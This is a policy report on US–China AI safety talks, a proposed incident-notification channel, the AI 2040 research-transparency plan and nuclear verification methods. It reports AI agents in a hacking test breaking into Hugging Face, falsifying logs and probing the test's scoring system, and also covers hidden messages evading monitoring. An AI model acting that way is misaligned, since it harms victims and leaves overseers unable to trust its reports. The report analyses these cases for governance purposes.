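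The two governments also seem readiest to begin with methods. In November the US Treasury secretary said that they would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They could start as the network did in 2024, with an open-weight model that both sides can download. If American and Chinese testers ran it with the same questions, number of attempts and token budget, they could compare scores and trace any disagreement to its cause. Neither side would reveal anything about an unreleased model, and each would better understand any score the other later reported for one.

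## The US–China dialogue and AI incident channel

In September 2026, after three years of on-and-off talks, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in a rival country, officials might have only hours to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The two governments have not said publicly what would oblige either side to use the channel.

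### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, their governments held what the Los Angeles Times calls their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The two leaders authorized formal talks, which opened in Geneva in May 2024.

The delegations in Geneva were badly matched in expertise and aims. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Chinese officials saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, as earlier climate talks had done, while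 the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks.

Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose limiting any capability. He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence was coming, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

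Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, Peru, that November that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before its publication. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower wording, software could still sort radar warnings or recommend targets as long as a person made the final decision. The promise is very hard to check because neither country would let the other inspect the software in its nuclear command system.

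Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped run it survived the change of administration.

### The return to talks after Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos changed attitudes in Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026, because officials could see the damage a model so good at hacking might do to banks, hospitals and government databases. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI with China but had not decided how formal it should be. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

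Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan as a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This was an easier starting point than the Geneva debate about runaway AI, since neither government wants criminals to have a model like Mythos. Even so, the talks took months to arrange. In early September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on the subject.

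Trade negotiators had by then taken over from the diplomats and technology officials of 2024. Bessent leads for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. According to a Fudan University analysis, the trade teams were a practical choice because they already meet often and have a fairly stable relationship. The analysis also predicts that they will steer the AI talks towards export controls, the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

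China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to CCTV News. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line" for AI security incidents, ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported. The two sides had earlier discussed a system for notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

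### What the two governments announced in September

Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit a few days later, and each government published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. The Chinese foreign ministry's version is almost identical, but it uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next meeting in November rather than by November.

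The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference would matter if someone later read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems. That reading would leave out less capable agents, which can also shut down a hospital and would make a rival just as anxious to know whether anyone had sent them.

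Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was also unclear what notifications the governments would give each other. A Chinese participant in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to work on specific problems in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account listed several of these problems: how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what to do about a government that failed to report.

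### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. He also confirmed that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

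Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

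Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave many smaller uses of force to machines. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Global Times's account of the meeting mentioned Xi's general appeal for human control but no military agreement.

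It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. In a Caixin opinion article on November 24, Gilad Abiri still expected it that month and suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue at APEC, but they could still have met on November 27, eight days after the summit.

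The same article covers remarks at a Hong Kong forum that suggest the main rules were still unsettled. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said the two countries should put the mechanism into practice by aligning their definitions of AI accidents and deciding which ones they must report.

### How an incident channel would work

A working channel needs answers to five practical questions. The September texts answer none of them, but specialists have offered suggestions.

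| Part of the channel | What the governments must decide | Suggestions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which incidents require a notice | An agent entering computers without permission, or an accident causing serious physical or economic harm |
| Domestic reporting | Which companies must inform their own government, and how soon | A legal duty on major AI companies |
| Named office | Who sends and receives messages at any hour | Technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators |
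| Message content | What every notice must include | Chinese commentators list this as a subject for the talks |
| Follow-up | When to send corrections, and how to respond to a missing notice | Some form of enforcement, in the same Chinese commentary |

Analysts differ on what would trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce many notices about trivial break-ins, while Chan's could miss a harmless intrusion into a power company that looked like preparation for war. Since the aim is to prevent a misreading, a better trigger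 might be any event that the other side could reasonably mistake for a deliberate attack.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, and often a criminal gang's attack. It will not announce an attack by its own spies, so its silence on the channel would never prove that it wasn't behind an intrusion. If an incident affected nuclear command systems, Sisson would want the message to reach both leaders quickly.

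Triolo points out that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The American reporting practices of October 2026 are voluntary, so Washington could promise to notify Beijing only of incidents that companies chose to report or officials discovered themselves. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, and Gong has called for mandatory incident reporting. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out arrangements first because federal cooperation might be slow. California can require companies to report incidents, but it can't run a national crisis channel with Beijing.

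The choice of office to run the incident channel affects whether anyone answers it. Trade negotiators can agree to set up a channel, but they are poorly placed to interpret server logs during an overnight emergency. The Chinese military's refusal to take an American call during the 2023 balloon crisis suggests that an emergency phone line is not enough. If technical officers exchanged test messages every week and sometimes reported minor incidents, they would have a routine to follow when something serious happened.

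### A notice about the Hugging Face attack

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 of them broke in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report.

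The attack was therefore public for four days before its source became public. During that time, American officials might have suspected China, while Chinese companies that publish models on the platform might have suspected American spies. The US government had nothing to admit yet, but either government could have used a channel to ask whether the other knew who was behind the attack. Rules that provide only for notices after a confirmed accident would not cover such questions.

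The invented notice below is from Washington to Beijing on July 21. It assumes that OpenAI had told the US government what it knew, including that some logs were false.

| Field | What the notice could say | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "AI agents in an American company's cybersecurity test entered Hugging Face's systems without permission between July 11 and 13." | The test questions and how the company scored them |
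| Origin | "The company believes its agents were responsible. We have no evidence that any person or government agency ordered the attack." | The model's weights and training method, and possibly its name |
| Danger to China | "We do not yet know whether the agents reached computers in China. Please check for connections from the attached addresses on these dates." | The names of other victims |
| Present state | "The company is containing the agents. They falsified some logs, so our account may change." | The exact method they used to falsify the logs |
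| Protection | "We will send a repair for any software flaw that also affects your networks." | Working attack code, and details of the flaw until a repair exists |
| Contact | "This officer will answer questions at any hour and send an update within 48 hours." | The company's internal security arrangements |

The list of addresses and times would be the most useful part for a Chinese official, because technicians could compare it with their own records. Matching connections would give them some reason to believe the notice, but they still could not verify that nobody had ordered the attack. A government could even misuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident, and that lie would be much harder to expose than a false missile-launch notice.

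A later investigation could strengthen the claim that the attack was unplanned. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked. The US government could have sent these findings to Beijing, along with corrections to the first notice. Even if Chinese officials distrusted METR, they could have asked specific questions about its evidence.

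The notice would tell Beijing that a group of AI agents could break into a major platform without a person directing each step. Hugging Face had already disclosed this attack, so the notice would reveal little more. Reporting an accident that stayed inside a company's own laboratory, however, might reveal an unreleased model's abilities, and the rival would have no intrusion to misinterpret. The two governments could sensibly exclude such accidents from a first agreement, unless the agents might still escape.

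Accidents can cross borders, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche, who warned that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Australia had little reason to suspect an attack because it is an American ally, but Chinese officials would be much more likely to suspect one.

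### Warning a rival while keeping the lead

The day after the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and would not slow down. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His estimate is longer than Epoch AI's average of seven months. His refusal is consistent with the agreement to warn, because the sample notice contains no training method and a Chinese developer could not use it to build a better model.

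Bessent also promised to exchange practices for testing advanced models. This comes closer to the limit of what can be shared, because some elicitation methods would also help China's developers. The governments could begin with incident notices and general testing standards before deciding how much of the more sensitive material to share.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has recommended both a longer American lead and joint guidelines with China. These aims are compatible if the guidelines cover developers' conduct, such as how securely they should isolate hacking tests, rather than ways to make models more capable. The aims would conflict if China insisted on easier access to chips in return. China might well ask for this, since it raised export controls in Geneva.

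American specialists disagree about whether the US lead makes cooperation easier. Chan thinks Trump's confidence gives him more freedom to approve talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations stresses that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He suspects the September results are near the limit of what the relationship allows. Both could be right, since a president who feels safely ahead may allow a narrow channel but refuse anything that might help China catch up.

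American companies run most of the largest frontier systems, and the best-known escapes of 2026 involved American agents. If that continued, the United States would send more notices than it received, and critics could say the channel favored China. The United States would still benefit, because a Chinese official who understood that an intrusion was accidental would be less likely to retaliate. But if few notices came back, American officials would have trouble telling whether China had few accidents or was concealing them.

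Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts China's account of its own ambitions. He does not believe that its leaders are uninterested in artificial general intelligence or unaware of its risks, and he says Chinese companies fell behind because they lacked computing power. The Los Angeles Times adds that Beijing has won concessions before by negotiating as the weaker party, including when it joined the World Trade Organization. This warning matters more for a treaty limiting AI development than for an incident channel, where China would gain little from appearing weak.

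Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Trump approved a small step despite that opposition in the agreement four months later. But in Shenzhen he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice in the discussion, so the two governments may disagree about where it should lead even if they agree on the rules for notices.

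Chinese views vary too. In November, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, argued that AI should be mainly a field for cooperation and that both countries should avoid defining national security too broadly (吳, *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*). Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He rejected a general slowdown, but a notice about a system that had exceeded its design limits would fit his position.

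Researchers at Tsinghua University make the more direct case for a channel. A text from Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre, warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in AI Safety in China shares this fear and calls a broad cooperation framework unrealistic. She recommends narrower work, including exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on hypothetical accidents, and talks on terminology. An exercise would be an easy way to test the channel. Each side could receive the same description of a fictional break-in and write a notice about it, and officials would quickly learn whether the other side's notice contained the information they needed.

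Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. As long as the trade teams also run the AI dialogue, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt incident warnings when the two governments trust each other least. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but only if each side protects the sensitive information it receives. A permanent technical office would be more likely than trade negotiators to keep the channel open during a tariff dispute.

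## A plan to publish nearly all frontier research: AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China have their companies publish almost all of their AI research. This goes much further than warning a rival about an AI incident, which a government can do without revealing how anyone trained the model. The proposal appears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario in which the two governments agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

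The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, while Plan A is a recommendation. The group tests a policy by working out in detail what might happen if governments adopted it, a method Lawfare calls "scenario scrutiny". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of Plan A's four main principles is "total research transparency", the group's name for publishing nearly everything. The group compared this with three alternatives.

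### The four options

The group set three conditions for any transparency rules. Each government must be able to see how the other country uses its AI chips without having to trust it. No one, including a foreign intelligence service, must be able to steal model weights, because a stolen model would help criminals and speed up covert projects. The public must keep its access to frontier models, since the group thinks people learn much more by using a model than by reading its test results.

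| Option | Who sees the research | What stays inside the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers on the site and auditors from both countries. Outsiders read reports that both sides have approved | The research itself, and anything the two sides cut from the reports |
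| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site | Everything except finished weights, which go to the data centres that serve customers |
| A halt | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Existing code and methods, since inspectors examine the machines without digital access to them |

Under filtered transparency, researchers would work at a guarded site beside their computers. They could go home, and the group expects most leaks to come from the researchers. The two governments could choose how much to cut from the auditors' reports. This option would come close to full publication if they cut little and would resemble algorithmic security if they cut a lot.

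Algorithmic security is stricter than Aschenbrenner's sealed offices, because the researchers and auditors could not leave or send messages out. Even a censored report could carry stolen information in a hidden code. The governments would learn too little to supervise the auditors, so they would have to trust the auditors' judgement.

In the scenario, the two countries halt large-scale research for about six months in 2029. A separate proposal, Plan S, involves a longer halt and resembles MIRI's draft agreement. The authors told one reader that Plan S might even be better than Plan A, but it would leave no new frontier research to disclose.

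### Inside a transparent data centre

Total research transparency requires two types of data centre. Companies would train models and run experiments in research data centres, then send the finished weights to serving data centres, which handle customers' requests. Customers could send any request, but only checked answers from approved models could leave the serving data centres.

Each research data centre would sort its information into three databases:

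- The opaque internal database would hold weights, some training data, some training settings and the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it works. Nobody could look at these directly, including the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, instructions to models and the models' written reasoning. Only people on the site could read it directly.
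- The transparent public database would record everything that entered or left the site. Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, and the material would then become public.

Outsiders could also buy computing time at the site and have the same access as a company's researchers. For example, a university group could experiment on a half-trained model or ask an AI to search the internal records and report on one line of research. The companies would still own and run the machines. American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would check that the records were complete.

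The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, makes the requirement sound milder in his Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post mentions publishing "basic information", such as the size of training runs. Companies could do that without revealing any methods, whereas total research transparency would expose the code.

The plan would also let safety researchers study some of what customers do. Data centres would record the use of AI in dangerous fields, such as chip manufacturing or research relevant to engineered pandemics, and guards would carry the records to the research sites. Ordinary conversations could go unrecorded, though they would be entirely free of recording only on models behind the frontier.

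*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would let governments read almost anything people do with AI. By its account, the plan would allow 100,000 advanced chips to serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody stores their data, and up to 100 billion to run without that guarantee. The plan's authors replied that it would still work if a much larger share of chips had the guarantee, and that governments and companies could abuse surveillance at least as easily under most of the alternatives. They largely accepted a further objection, that the plan has no mechanism to stop a government from dropping the privacy rules later.

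### What the outgoing limit can stop

The group would cap the information leaving a research data centre at about one megabyte per second. Users would bid for shares of this capacity, and a copy of whatever they took out would go into a free public database.

Suppose that a model's weights fill 5 terabytes and that the code used to train it fills 10 megabytes. At one megabyte, or 10⁶ bytes, per second, the transfers would take:

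weights: 5 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

code: 10⁷ ÷ 10⁶ = 10 seconds

The limit therefore protects the weights while letting the methods out, as the group intends. Stealing the weights would take up the entire connection for 58 days, and other users would notice that they could not download anything. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of the traffic would need almost 16 years.

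Small models would be easier to steal, because a 50-gigabyte file could leave in about 14 hours. A thief inside the data centre might therefore distil some of the large model's ability into a smaller one and steal that instead. The limit also does not apply to the route that carries finished weights to the data centres serving customers, because that route has to be much faster. Those data centres would need their own protection.

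According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, AI 2040 concedes in a footnote that someone could do forbidden research by hiding messages in the monitored traffic. The plan sets a numerical target for tracking chips (99.99 percent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 percent of computing power) but none for hidden messages. The commenter reasonably asked for one, because without it neither government could judge how well the monitoring worked.

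### How much would leak

The group estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. The figures depend on how much progress comes from ideas that are easy to pass on, such as a new model design, and how much from large improvements in training data. Much of that data would stay in-house even under total transparency, which helps explain why the first figure is not 100 percent.

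These numbers are weak evidence. AI 2040 calls them very rough best guesses, says its writers are not security experts, and invites experts to make better forecasts. The numbers also have no stated time period, so a method that leaked after a week would count the same as one that leaked after five years. The estimates may change too, since the group was still correcting the scenario and its supplements in late September, according to a column by the company Timewell.

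The group's recommendation depends most on the gap between 67 and 47 percent, which is how much more would leak if companies published their research instead of keeping it on guarded sites. Someone who thought guarded sites would leak only 20 percent would find publication much harder to accept.

The group doubts that anyone can protect algorithmic secrets from the most capable spies. In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that these secrets are harder to guard than model weights, but call the challenge "not intractable".

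### Testing the case on covert projects

The group accepts so much leakage because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects. It thinks a covert project would be short of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In one branch of the scenario, a Chinese covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for legal AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5 percent as much computing power as legal research.

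Better algorithms could gradually make up for this shortage. Suppose that they make training three times as efficient each year and that a fraction f of this progress leaks, so the covert project's efficiency grows by a factor of 3ᶠ each year. If it discovers nothing itself and never gets more chips, the time it needs to train a model that required 200 times its computing power at the start is:

years = ln 200 ÷ (f × ln 3)

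| Option | Share leaked (f) | Years at the usual rate of progress | Years if regulators halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 0.67 | 7 | 14 |
| Filtered transparency | 0.47 | 10 | 21 |
| Algorithmic security | 0.14 | 34 | 69 |

This calculation is much simpler than the group's own model, and it shows when a covert project would reach the starting frontier, not when it would overtake legal research. Even so, it suggests that regulators could gain more time by halving the rate of progress than by choosing filtered over total transparency. Similarly, the group's main answer to leaks is for governments to stop companies from developing dangerous new methods and let AI improve mostly through larger training runs.

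The result also depends on how many chips go uncounted. If 1.5 percent of the 2029 stock went missing, 3 million chips would be unaccounted for, six times as many as in the scenario. A project that gathered them all would reach the starting frontier in about five years under total research transparency. In practice, the missing chips might be broken or scattered among many owners.

Published methods could help people outside covert projects too. One reader argued that a new technique might make existing open-weight models dangerous, and the argument seems to have gone unanswered. A technique that needed little computing power might run on too few chips for inspectors to notice.

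Another reader wanted nearly the opposite of the group's proposal. Only researchers with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and passing them on would be a crime. The United States and China would station officials in each other's laboratories. The reader noted that Google had published the Transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success, and argued that secrecy would delay such breakthroughs. The group replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

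A third participant pointed out that, under the secretive version, the American and Chinese governments would both know about any extremely efficient method. Those governments are also best able to run a covert project, so secrecy would keep the method from everyone except the two parties most likely to misuse it. This is a strong reply if the main fear is a covert state project, but it does not address the risk from criminals or small groups, who would benefit more from publication.

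### Testing the case on regulation

Regulators would have to decide which capabilities were too dangerous and which methods to ban, but most experts who know the latest evidence now work for the companies they would regulate. Officials could ask rival companies to review each other's work. The companies would readily report a competitor's recklessness, but they might still unite against rules for the whole industry. The group argues that if the evidence were public, anyone could look for mistakes in a developer's safety case, the argument that its system is safe enough to build or use.

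A Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee about redactions and limited access makes the practical case for publication. Outsiders would not have to know in advance which facts would matter, and they could discuss the evidence with anyone from the first day. Enforcement would also become easier. For example, many companies say they do not intend to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, which could teach the models to disguise it, but several have admitted to training on it by accident. If the records were public, researchers at competing companies could report a violation immediately, even if nobody had defined "too much" precisely.

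This experience is good evidence that restricted access slows outside review, but not that governments would act wisely on better reviews. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports broad public knowledge of how companies train models, but objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban.

The critic's example comes from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a model that keeps learning while people use it. Researchers around the world notice at once because the results are public. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators think it is safe, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. Publication leads to an informed argument, but the outcome depends on which president has more power to threaten the other. The threats could be serious,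 because the plan also lets each country disable the other's AI data centres.

The authors answered that they had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better procedure. They said that deciding case by case with public evidence would still be better than the present arrangement. That comparison is fair, but governments would have to accept the new vulnerability before they knew how disputes would end.

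A reader of the group's announcement imagined a less dramatic failure, in which an Indian company publishes a paper too vague for others to reconstruct its method. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased models and an underwater data centre that harms fish. European and American companies copy the method before the regulator acts. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Access to the code would solve the problem of vague papers, but it would not give regulators more time to read what companies publish. The reader accepted that AI assistants might help but did not expect them to fix the bureaucracy.

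The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that "a cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate to ban only egregiously dangerous research, and that the public could see the evidence behind each ban. The public could criticize a bad decision, but would still depend on the same regulators to reverse it.

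### Incentives inside the companies

AI 2040 predicts that publication would weaken the race between companies. For example, a company that privately developed neuralese, internal reasoning that people cannot read, might gain an advantage and then have a reason to tell regulators that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded. The company would have little reason to pay for the research if competitors would get the method immediately.

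One reader replied that the group underestimates the advantage of being first. Another described a podcast interview with Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, in which the interviewer argued that publication might speed up the research that the group wants to slow, because freedom to publish attracts researchers, as it did at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years. According to this reader, Dean found the argument compelling and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. If so, the plan depends even more heavily on good regulators.

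The group admits that publication could discourage honest safety research. A company that found its model lying to users could not keep the result private, so it might avoid looking for such behaviour and pay for reassuring but useless studies instead. Filtered transparency would reduce this temptation because only auditors and other companies would see embarrassing results. Under total research transparency, however, outsiders with enough money could buy computing time and run the tests that companies might avoid.

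### Lost property and the American lead

Leading AI companies would lose much of the value of their research. The group considers better algorithms these companies' main advantage over competitors and expects the companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose publication. The METR employee agrees that governments would have to strong-arm some of the world's most powerful companies, and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. The plan would probably also reduce the part of that lead that comes from having more chips.

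"AI 2040" treats some of this loss as a benefit. If companies in many countries had similar AI systems, no single company or government could easily dominate the others. Public training records would also make it harder to build a model that secretly served its owner. American officials who believe their country should lead would see little benefit in preventing any one country from dominating.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this is why the two governments would fail to agree. China would gain access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. But if the United States kept a decisive lead, Chinese leaders would see the deal as a way to hold their country back.

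China might not want even the generous version. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months and doubts that Chinese leaders would accept such intrusive rules to escape a danger they may not see. The authors replied that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. But the plan needs both countries to agree, and the country in front would then be less interested.

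Friedman reports that the authors see about a 48 percent chance that the deal will fail or be badly weakened in its first decade. If that happened, the United States could not take back what its companies had published. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that dozens of laboratories might then be able to build superintelligence, instead of one or two. The authors had told the same reader that better verification would rule out covert projects by 2040, but verification would not help if the deal broke down earlier or if the laboratories operated openly. Another reader sensibly concluded that governments this uncertain should prefer rules they can reverse.

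### Whether the two states could keep the bargain

Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. He argues that the plan gives each country the other's strengths. The American government would have to direct private companies as forcefully as China's does, although Congress, the courts and data centre owners could obstruct it. The Chinese government would have to let outsiders audit sensitive sites and accept limits on the Communist Party's power.

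A reader raised the related problem that the Party's leaders might lose influence under a deal that made ordinary Chinese people richer. The authors replied that these leaders would be in much greater danger if the United States built superintelligence first. That argument could persuade a leader who shared the authors' view of the technology, but Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled.

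Friedman also disputes the claim that the two governments could verify the deal without trust. They would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and each would have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. Full publication would reduce the risk of spying on research methods, since fewer of them would be secret, but it would not protect military work in the same data centres.

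He recommends starting with smaller measures, including notices between governments, supervised access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities, and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Most of these would let companies keep their training methods private.

The METR employee also expects governments to settle for less than full publication and rely on outside auditors, but warns that this would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems. The employee wants more assessors to work inside the companies, where they might be able to examine the whole training process without first explaining what they expected to find. The company would not have to publish the process.

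## Proving compliance without revealing the research

An assessor inside an AI company sees its secrets, so the company would be unlikely to admit one from a rival government. The rival's inspectors would need a way to confirm one fact about a training run and learn nothing else. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, because an inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to confirm it is real may also learn how to build one. A solution would be valuable because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing of military use.

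### Information barriers and the Trilateral Initiative

An information barrier encloses a measuring instrument and lets out only a yes or no, for example by lighting a green or red lamp. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed an inspection system around such barriers between 1996 and 2002. Under this Trilateral Initiative, the two countries would have put plutonium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring while its form was still classified.

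Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the negotiators first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets, but found none. They settled on a barrier that would check whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Inspectors would not have learned the exact mass or the shape. They also would not have learned whether the object was a warhead, because the negotiators expected that question to raise far greater security concerns. As a working standard, the negotiators assumed that a country might change the strategic balance by taking back about 1 percent of the monitored material.

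The joint working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent such inspections. However, VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar at a Vienna disarmament centre, lists one unresolved issue, which is how to authenticate the instruments. If Russia supplied the detector, American inspectors would want to open it and look for hidden switches, but the Russians might then worry that the Americans had added something to it.

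Meanwhile, new presidents had taken office in both countries, and their administrations decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it. Each country was supposed to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did.

### The zero-knowledge warhead test

When an information barrier checks only a few agreed properties, a host who knows the thresholds knows exactly which diversions will pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed this out in 2012 in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, and proposed comparing each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors already trusted. To do this without recording any secrets, they borrowed a method from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

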